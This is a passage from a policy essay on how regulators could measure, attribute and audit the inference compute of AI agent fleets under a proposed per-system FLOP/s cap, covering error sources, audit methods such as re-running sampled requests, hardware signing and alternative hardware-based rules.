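Training compute is C = N × L × H × U, where N is the number of chips, L the duration in seconds, H each chip's peak speed and U the average fraction of that speed the chips achieve. In one of the European Commission's examples, a developer used 370,000 H100 chip-hours to train a model. With a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s per chip and 50% utilization, the training compute is about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

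The architecture method multiplies the number of training passes by the operations in each pass. For a large dense language model, this comes to roughly six operations per parameter per training token. Two are for the forward pass, as in inference, and four are for the backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the weights.

The Commission also had to decide whether to count discarded work. If a company generates 100 samples of private synthetic training data and keeps the best 10, it has to count the compute for all 100. It doesn't have to count failed experiments that only taught its researchers something, or the compute its chips use to recalculate intermediate results to save memory. Applied to inference, the same reasoning would mean counting the compute for answers that nobody sees, but not for rebuilding a deleted KV cache.

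The 30% margin is tighter than it looks. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research center, compared hardware and architecture estimates for 23 models and found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Because the Commission lets companies choose either method, two companies could follow the guidelines in good faith and report figures 40% apart for the same training run. The study recommended using the harmonic mean of the two estimates instead. For estimates of 1 and 1.4, that is 1.17, which is within about 20% of both.

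If we treat 30% as twice the standard uncertainty and apply the JCGM's formulas to Aguirre's cap, a regulator could certify systems measured below 7.7 × 10^19 FLOP/s as compliant. To be 99.9% sure of a breach, it would need a reading of about 1.9 × 10^20, nearly twice the cap. An error margin that is acceptable for deciding who has to file paperwork is therefore too wide for punishing anyone close to a hard cap.

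### Why an inference rate is harder

A training run has one compute total, and the company usually controls all the chips that contribute to it. Temporary measurement errors partly cancel over the months of the run. But a cap on FLOP/s applies at every moment, so a company has to measure continuously, and a violation may last only a minute. Checking every minute would also produce more than 500 false alarms a year if each check had a one-in-a-thousand chance of flagging a system that runs just within the cap.

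Utilization is also much harder to guess for inference than for training. Erben and colleagues put it at 20% to 60% for language model training, so a company that guessed 40% would be off by at most a factor of two. The inference steps timed earlier on an H100 ranged from 0.2% of peak speed, for one request decoding alone, to about two thirds, for a long prompt. For those steps, the same guess could be off by a factor of 200.

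The hardware method can't separate users either. Erben and colleagues note that chips report utilization for the whole device, not for each program that shares it, and in a batch hundreds of users share a single program. They recommend the hardware method to regulators because it is simple and doesn't reveal how a company trains its models, but they concede that only the architecture method can separate one kind of work from another. A per-system cap needs that detail, so providers would have to disclose active parameters, attention formulas and token counts, which they may regard as confidential.

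### Number formats

According to Erben and colleagues, chips typically run twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit. A rate of 10^20 FLOP/s is about 100,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic but about 50,000 in 8-bit. Aguirre notes that rated performance can vary by a factor of ten or more with precision and chip architecture.

The Commission tells companies to count all operations equally, whatever their format. Erben and colleagues had recommended this because precision makes only a marginal difference to capability among models trained with the same number of operations. Aguirre prefers to standardize on 16-bit operations and convert the rest.

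The EU's rule is better for a meter that counts tokens. A model performs the same number of operations per token with 16-bit weights as with 4-bit weights, so the format has no effect if all operations count equally. If a regulator instead weighted operations by their number of bits, a company could cut its figure fourfold by moving from 16-bit to 4-bit weights. The agent would still produce the same number of tokens, possibly with little loss of quality.

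Equal counting is less convenient if the regulator uses hardware ratings, because the company has to report which format each chip used. When programs with different formats share a chip, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak speed for the smallest format. This overestimates the compute, which is safer than underestimating it when enforcing a cap. A meter based on tokens avoids the problem.

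### An error budget

An error budget lists each source of error, its size, and whether it shrinks as the number of requests grows. If the errors on individual requests are random and independent, the relative error of a total over N similar requests falls as 1/√N. For example, random errors of 9% per request would leave 2.7% over 11 requests and 0.7% over 187, the median and maximum request counts for the software repair runs in *Talaria*. A bias pushes every request's estimate in the same direction, so its relative size stays the same however many requests an agent makes.

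The last column of the table gives the lowest and highest figures that the choice can produce for the same system, using the example agents and clusters from earlier. If a cap falls between the two, the choice determines whether the system is legal.

| Source of error | Size in the evidence | Does it average out? | Direction | Caps it could decide (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing shared costs | L1 error of 0.13 to 0.72 for the token rule, 0.004 to 0.064 for StepSplit, zero for operations | Only the random part | The token rule overcharges long prompts | None, if the meter counts operations |
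| Cached text | Factor of 1.4 to 5 in prompt tokens at Microsoft, 200 in the 100-call example | No | Lower if the meter counts only fresh work | 10^13 to 2 × 10^15 |
| Discarded tokens | Factor of about 1.2 to 8 in decode operations | No | Too low if the meter counts delivered tokens | 2 × 10^13 to 1.6 × 10^14 |
| Measurement boundary | 2,000 times too high if each user is assigned the cluster's speed, 60 times too low if the meter misses prefill machines | No | Either | 5 × 10^14 to 10^18 |
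| Number format | Factor of 2 to 4 | No | Lower if the rule converts by bits | 5 × 10^12 to 2 × 10^13 |
| Time window | Factor of 330 between the busiest second and the hour | Yes, if agents act independently | Lower for longer windows | 6 × 10^12 to 2 × 10^15 |
| Unlinked agents | Factor of 2 if half the compute is missing, 51 if only the lead agent counts | No | Too low | 2 × 10^13 to the fleet's total |

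Most of these errors come from choices that a law could make in advance. Once it specifies how to count cached text, rejected guesses, number formats and time windows, every provider that follows the rules should get nearly the same figure. The architecture count is quite accurate. For Llama 3.1 405B's training, Erben and colleagues found that the simple formula differed by only about 6% from a detailed calculation that included long texts. Inference on long contexts needs the detailed version, because attention can take more operations than multiplying by the weights.

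A legal definition can't fix the undercount from unlinked agents, and that undercount multiplies every other error. Suppose a provider reports 10^19 FLOP/s for a fleet of agents that mostly read, but has missed half of the agents. If the law counts cached text in full and the provider did not, and this raises the figure fivefold as in Microsoft's Deep Research data, the true rate is 10^20 FLOP/s. The two errors use up the whole tenfold margin of Aguirre's safe harbor.

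Operators can also exploit biases. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, warn that technical ambiguities in compute accounting create loopholes that can undermine thresholds. An operator can't gain much from random noise, but it can choose to cache more text, spread work over a longer window or omit an agent's ID. A regulator should therefore worry more about a twofold error that the operator controls than about one that nobody controls.

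#### Errors in the energy meter

Even a meter with a perfect rule for dividing energy would have some error. When Luo and colleagues repeated identical runs on an H100, the energy varied by 0.1% to 4.3%, and the fitted energy for reading the weights differed by 3.0% to 3.7% between two chips of the same model. These variations are small compared with most of the budget.

Measuring live makes the energy figures less accurate. StepSplit's online ledger had L1 errors of 0.086 and 0.114 in two tests, compared with at most 0.040 when it replayed the scheduler after the run. A provider can bill customers provisionally and make corrections later, but a system that automatically stops agents that exceed a cap would have to rely on the live figure.

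The token rule's error is larger, and much of it is bias. In the JouleShare tests, Luo and colleagues found that the gap between token shares and Shapley shares persisted across three kinds of data center chip and models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Even after a million requests, the rule would attribute too much compute to an agent that always sent long prompts alongside short ones.

#### When the time window stops mattering

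The time window looks like the largest source of error for a single agent, but its effect nearly disappears for large fleets. For the earlier agent that makes one call a minute for ten minutes of each hour, the standard deviation of the per-second rate is about 17 times the hourly average.

For N agents that act independently, the standard deviation of their combined rate is 17/√N times the average. That is 55% for 1,000 agents, about 4% for the 160,000 agents that together average 10^18 FLOP/s, and 0.4% for the 16 million that average 10^20. At that scale, a one-second window and a one-hour window would usually give almost the same result.

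The calculation fails if the agents start together. If the 51 agents all write during the same two minutes of every ten, their peak is five times their average, and the ratio would be the same for a million synchronized agents. An operator can choose the timing, so the regulator still has to specify a window.

### Which errors matter at which cap

At 10^20 FLOP/s, lost links and caching rules matter more than how a batch's compute is divided among its requests. The division doesn't affect a count of operations. If the meter measured energy instead, the shares within a batch would still add up to the batch's total, so errors among one operator's own requests would cancel. Five million decoding sessions would fill about 19,500 batches of 256 requests, and if the provider served them together, those batches would contain hardly any of other customers' requests. If the provider spread them thinly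 among other customers' requests, the token rule's bias would remain, but it would still be smaller than the error a missing link can cause.

Failing to link sessions to the same system can put the reported figure below the cap even if there is no other error. For example, a system running eight million decoding sessions uses 1.6 × 10^20 FLOP/s, which exceeds the cap. If the provider can link fewer than five million of those sessions to the system, the reported figure is below the cap.

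The caching rule can do the same. Suppose 2.7 million agents each write for two minutes of every ten and work from the same 100,000 tokens of code. Generating their output takes an average of about 10^19 FLOP/s. If the meter counts the code once for each agent every ten minutes, the total rises to 10^20 FLOP/s. If it counts the code once for the whole fleet, the total stays at about 10^19 FLOP/s. The choice of rule therefore changes the fleet's size under the cap almost tenfold.

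Near the reporting threshold of 10^18 FLOP/s, the main danger is using the whole cluster's speed as each system's rate, which puts every user of a 1,000-chip cluster at the threshold. Batching matters here in the sense that this method doesn't divide the batch at all. Counting by tokens avoids the error. Mistakes also have milder consequences at this level, because a company that crosses the threshold only has to file a report.

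A cap near one agent's ordinary rate would change the ranking of the sources of error, but the division of a batch wouldn't rank first. One such cap is 10^14 FLOP/s, the rate of five decoding sessions on the example model. An agent without helpers has no links to helpers that could be lost, although its operator could still divide its requests among several IDs. The time window would matter most, because the agent that makes one call a minute is far below the cap over an hour but far above it in its busiest second. The rule for counting cached text would come next, because it determines whether the agent in the 100-call example is above or below the cap. Discarded tokens could also push a session over the cap if the server checked many guesses at once.

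How a batch is divided matters less than these unless the regulator measures energy or chip time. If the regulator counts operations, other users affect an agent's rate only by changing how fast it runs, as when a neighbor's long prompt slows every decoding request in the same step. At night, when the server is quiet, the same agent would decode faster and show a higher rate for the same work. A one-minute window smooths out isolated long steps, but it can't remove a difference that lasts for hours. A regulator who wanted a cap this low would have to decide whether an agent should be able to break it just because the server was quiet.

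## Who could check the figures

All of these estimates assume that the provider keeps complete and honest records. A regulator who doubts those records needs independent evidence of the same work, but no outsider sees all of that work.

### Who sees what

Only the provider holds the serving engine's scheduler log. Each of the chips' energy counters gives one total for everything that ran. The customer sees an answer and a token count. The provider usually hides the model's reasoning but still bills for it, so the customer can't count the reasoning tokens. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) warns that a company selling an agent service could also inflate the number of calls the agent makes.

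Computing overhead doesn't justify a provider skipping the log, since the online energy ledger that Luo and colleagues built took less than 1% of the average step time. Once a second, the ledger scales the energy shares it assigns to requests to match the chip's energy counter. In two tests with 32 requests each, the shares added up to within 0.2% of the measured energy.

That agreement shows that the bookkeeping worked, but it is little evidence that the shares were right, because they are scaled to match the meter. The live shares still had an L1 error of about 0.1 against Shapley values. A ledger of operations would not need the scaling or a later correction.

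### Checking the parts against the total

A regulator who can't verify individual shares can still add them up and compare the total with the compute the hardware performed. If the total is lower, the provider has left something out. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes such a check for cloud companies that rent out chips. The cloud company estimates each customer's compute with the formula from the European Commission's hardware method. It then compares the sum over all customers with the chip-hours it billed, and reports twice a year to the US export control agency or to accredited auditors. This check isn't detailed enough for a per-system cap, because a cloud company sees an AI company as a single customer and can't see that company's users.

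An auditor with access to the scheduler log could check the figures better by calculating how much energy the logged work should have used and comparing that with the meter. StepSplit's energy formula can predict that total from the log. On static batches with the lengths of real conversations, its average error for Qwen2.5-7B was 0.6% to 2.8%.

Energy measurements could miss an unlogged request in a full batch because it uses hardly any extra energy. In the decode steps with 256 requests described earlier, each request added about 0.27% of the energy. An error of 1% in the predicted energy would hide about four unlogged requests in every step, and an error of 3% would hide about eleven.

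Without the log, an energy total is a much weaker check. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute* (2026) derives how much hidden work could fit under an energy reading. Leaving out a smaller term for idle overhead, the formula is:

hidden share of capacity = declared share × (spread in energy per declared operation) ÷ (lowest energy per hidden operation)

Suppose a data center's declared work fills 60% of its capacity, and the energy per operation could be up to 10% above or below the auditor's estimate. Hidden work that needs half the estimated energy per operation could then fill 0.6 × 0.2 ÷ 0.5, or 24%, of the capacity without showing up in the total energy use. The room for hidden work grows with the amount of declared work. A provider can also make room by overstating how much compute its declared work needed, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists as an attack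 that verifiers should expect.

Even a total that matches the hardware can't show that the provider assigned the work to the right system. If the provider records half of the earlier system's eight million sessions under a second ID, it reports two legal systems instead of one illegal one, and the total doesn't change. An operator could also split the work between two companies, each with a total that matches its own hardware. The companies would have to share their records to reveal the split.

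### Audits of token counts

Because customers pay for reasoning they can't read, researchers have looked for ways to check the token count from outside. In *CoIn* (2025), a trusted third-party auditor builds a hash tree from fingerprints of the hidden tokens, so that altering any entry changes the value at the top. The auditor uses the tree to check the number of tokens and separately tests whether the hidden text is relevant enough to be real reasoning. The method caught up to 94.7% of inflated counts. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) trains a model to estimate the hidden count from the prompt and the answer, so it needs no cooperation from the provider. *Token Inflation* (2026) shows that dishonest providers can defeat published audits like these, and concludes that a reliable count has to rest on evidence of the computation itself.

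A provider can also increase the bill by making the model write more than it needs to. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) tested 15 commercial services for this and found behavior consistent with it, though not proof of it, in seven. If the model really generated the extra text, the chips performed the operations, and they belong in an operation count even if the bill is unfair.

All of this research looks for overcounting, which lets a provider overcharge. Under a compute cap, a provider would instead have an incentive to undercount. A regulator could make these incentives offset each other by requiring companies to calculate reported compute from the same token counts they bill, so that a provider who understated its compute would lose revenue. Cached and discarded tokens would still need their own entries. This approach also wouldn't work for free services or a company's internal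 agents, which nobody is billed for, and the internal agents of AI companies may be the ones a regulator worries about most.

### Re-running a sample of requests

To convert tokens into operations, a regulator also has to know which model produced them. A company near the cap could report a model with fewer active parameters than the one it runs. An auditor can test this by running some finished answers through the stated model.

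In *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), the provider and the auditor used the same random seed, the number that fixes the software's random choices. The auditor runs the prompt and the answer through a trusted copy of the model and compares each token with the one the copy would have picked. More than 98% of tokens matched when the provider was honest, and 300 output tokens were enough to detect a secret switch to 4-bit weights almost perfectly. Checking takes less chip time than generating because the auditor can process the whole answer at once, like a prompt. Chips often process prompt tokens (prefill) three to five times as fast as they generate output tokens (decode).

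The auditor needs the model's weights for this check, and companies with closed models won't share them. Zero-knowledge proofs would let a provider prove its computation without revealing the weights, but Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that took 803 seconds to prove one forward pass of a 13-billion-parameter model. At that speed, proving a 2,000-token answer would take more than 18 days.

*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) limits the computation spent on proofs by requiring very few of them. The provider first publishes a hash of its model. While serving, it records the scores behind each token choice and sends a hash of them with the answer. The auditor poses as an ordinary customer, then reveals itself and demands a proof of how far those scores were from the ones the hashed model would give. Recording slowed the service by 1% or less. Generating a proof took 400 to 900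 times as long as serving the request, and the prototype did this in a protected mode on an ordinary processor.

The test flagged 42% to 99% of requests served by a smaller model, but only 1.3% to 10.3% of those served in 8-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic. The estimated rate of false alarms was below one in 100,000. Low detection rates are enough if the provider cheats often. If it cheats on a tenth of requests and the test flags 1% of those, the number of audits needed for a 95% chance of catching it is:

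ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 0.1 × 0.01) ≈ 3,000

If the provider cheats on one request in a thousand, the number rises to about 300,000. One oversized fleet of agents could well be a small part of a large provider's traffic, and the auditor's test requests would never be part of that fleet. Guo and colleagues also assume that a cheating provider wants to save money, and they exclude attacks that increase its computing costs. But a company that evades a cap runs more computation than it reports. The comparison of scores would probably also flag an undeclared larger model, but they didn't test that.

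Replaying logged requests could expose extra requests hidden in the same batch, which an energy meter would miss. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) showed that an auditor can reproduce a result to the last bit, without slower kernels, if the provider discloses its hardware, its software and the size of each batch, which is one whole number per forward pass. If the provider leaves a request out of the log, it reports the wrong batch size, and the replay gives slightly different numbers for the requests that it did log.

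Re-running an answer can't always reveal whether other requests shared its batch. For prompts above roughly 4,000 tokens, prefill gave identical results at every batch size, so the check would miss a hidden request there. Some adjacent batch sizes also gave the same results during decode, and a few kernels for compressed weights give results that vary from run to run. Re-running an answer also can't reveal seven other answers that the provider generated and rejected, unless the auditor finds those requests too, and it can't show which agent the request served.

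### What the auditor learns about customers

The log for counting operations contains no customer text. Linking requests into agents also requires session and parent IDs, which would reveal how many agents a customer runs and when. Re-running a customer's request requires the full prompt and answer.

Someone also has to store the evidence, which Guo and colleagues estimate at about one kilobyte per token for the largest open models. A fleet of 50,000 sessions each writing 100 tokens a second, which is about Aguirre's reporting threshold, would produce some 430 terabytes a day. A provider could delete the records once the deadline for an audit had passed, but a shorter deadline would give the regulator less chance to look back.

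Governments that distrust each other would need stronger protection. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes devices on the network cables that hash everything entering and leaving a group of servers. Only the hashes leave the building. The inspecting country later picks some at random, and the operator loads the matching data into isolated machines on its own site, which re-run the work and release little more than a verdict. Cankaya aims for the whole system to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, also by Cankaya, estimates that the devices on a data center's outside links would cost under 0.01% of its upfront cost. The design is still a working draft, and some of its parts have not yet been built.

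A domestic regulator could probably manage with less, because it can send inspectors and fine a company that lies to them.

### Figures signed by the hardware

Aguirre wants reporting to eventually rely on hardware that signs the figures for every output, using a private key held in each chip. He also wants chips that connect only to approved chips, stop after a licensed amount of computation and stay below a speed limit. Under the plan in the appendixes to *Keep the Future Human*, clusters above 10^18 FLOP/s would need regular permission from a remote "governor", which would receive usage data but have no access to the model or the customers' text.

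Current chips have part of this. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that Nvidia's H100 supports a trusted execution environment, a protected mode that isolates code and data even from the chip's owner. In one design the survey covers, the chip signs reports on its own state using keys fused into it at the factory. The survey concludes that using this for governance still requires research and development. Guo and colleagues report that the protected mode slows an H100 by about 20%. They also point out that only certain Nvidia chips have it, while many services run on Google's or Amazon's chips.

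Signing a figure for each output is harder than signing a total, because a chip multiplies rows of numbers without recording which customer each row belongs to. The signature would have to cover the serving engine, and an approved ledger inside the protected environment would have to sign each request's token count, model hash and operations. Several machines may work on one answer, so their counts would have to be combined. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) uses FLOP counting across many chips as a worked example, but lists a tamper-evident enclosure and a trustworthy processor to do the checking as future projects.

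Once such hardware exists, it could verify the number of operations per request. The session and agent labels would still come from the customer's software, and the signature would prove only that the engine received them.

Rival governments may never trust the signatures. Cankaya advises researchers to give low priority to developing chips that both sides could trust, noting that three decades of work on nuclear treaty verification produced only extremely simple circuits of that kind.

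### Rules that need no attribution

Given these difficulties, a regulator might prefer to limit hardware. Suppose an ordinary chatbot service runs on 10,000 H100s in one data center, which together can perform about 10^19 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. The table compares Aguirre's cap with three rules that don't require dividing that figure among users.

| Rule | What inspectors check | Effect on the chatbot |
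|---|---|---|
| Per-system cap of 10^20 FLOP/s | Logs, links between requests, sampled answers | Answers users as before, but keeps logs that auditors can test |
| At most 128 closely connected chips | Cables and network speeds | Splits into 79 groups of chips |
| Whole cluster counts as one system, same cap | Number and type of chips | Reports to the regulator, needs regular permission and can't grow beyond about 100,000 chips in one cluster |
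| MIRI's draft agreement | Location of chips, and whether they train models | Moves to a monitored site and loses the option of large training runs |

The limit on connections comes from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which suggests groups of 128 chips with fast links within each group and very slow links outside it. The slow links can carry the text that users send and receive, but not the data that chips exchange when they train a large model together. They would barely affect a chatbot, because each group could serve its own users. 128 H100s have about 10 terabytes of memory, enough for a model with several trillion weights.

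The rule is a weak cap on inference, though. A group runs at about 1.3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, so no single stream of text could use more than that. But agents coordinate by exchanging text, and a link fast enough for customers' conversations is also fast enough for helper agents' reports, so an operator could spread millions of agents over thousands of groups.

Treating the cluster as one system limits fleets and is easy to check. Governments already run inspections of this type. According to *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026), Chinese operators report the peak speed of their hardware every quarter, and inspectors visit at least a tenth of machine rooms, chosen at random. The drawback, as with the strict reading of the causal graph, is that a service's figure grows with its number of users even if no answer comes faster.

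The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants a ban on superintelligence and employs Cankaya, has proposed an agreement that doesn't use inference rates. MIRI's *Summary* of its November 2025 draft describes a treaty between the United States and China that other countries could join. Any cluster above the equivalent of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move to a monitored site. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Runs above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal, as would using more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further. Inspectors could also restrict the speed of connections between chips, and a site would have to close if they couldn't verify what its chips were doing.

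Inspectors would still have to distinguish training from inference, but they wouldn't need to tell users apart. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 560,000 H100-hours at 50% utilization, or 8% of what the chatbot's 10,000 chips provide in a month. To rule out a hidden run of that size within a month, the company would have to account for more than 92% of its chip-hours, or more than 99% if the run could be spread over a year. An energy reading could miss 24% in the earlier example, which is far too much for this purpose, so inspectors would need logs and re-runs here too.

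The summary sets no limit on how fast a model may answer, so the chatbot's owner could keep its current model and run as many agents as its chips allow. The owner couldn't train a comparable replacement, since about 30 models had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025. A small firm that runs an open model on a single eight-chip server would fall below the threshold and could keep operating without inspectors.
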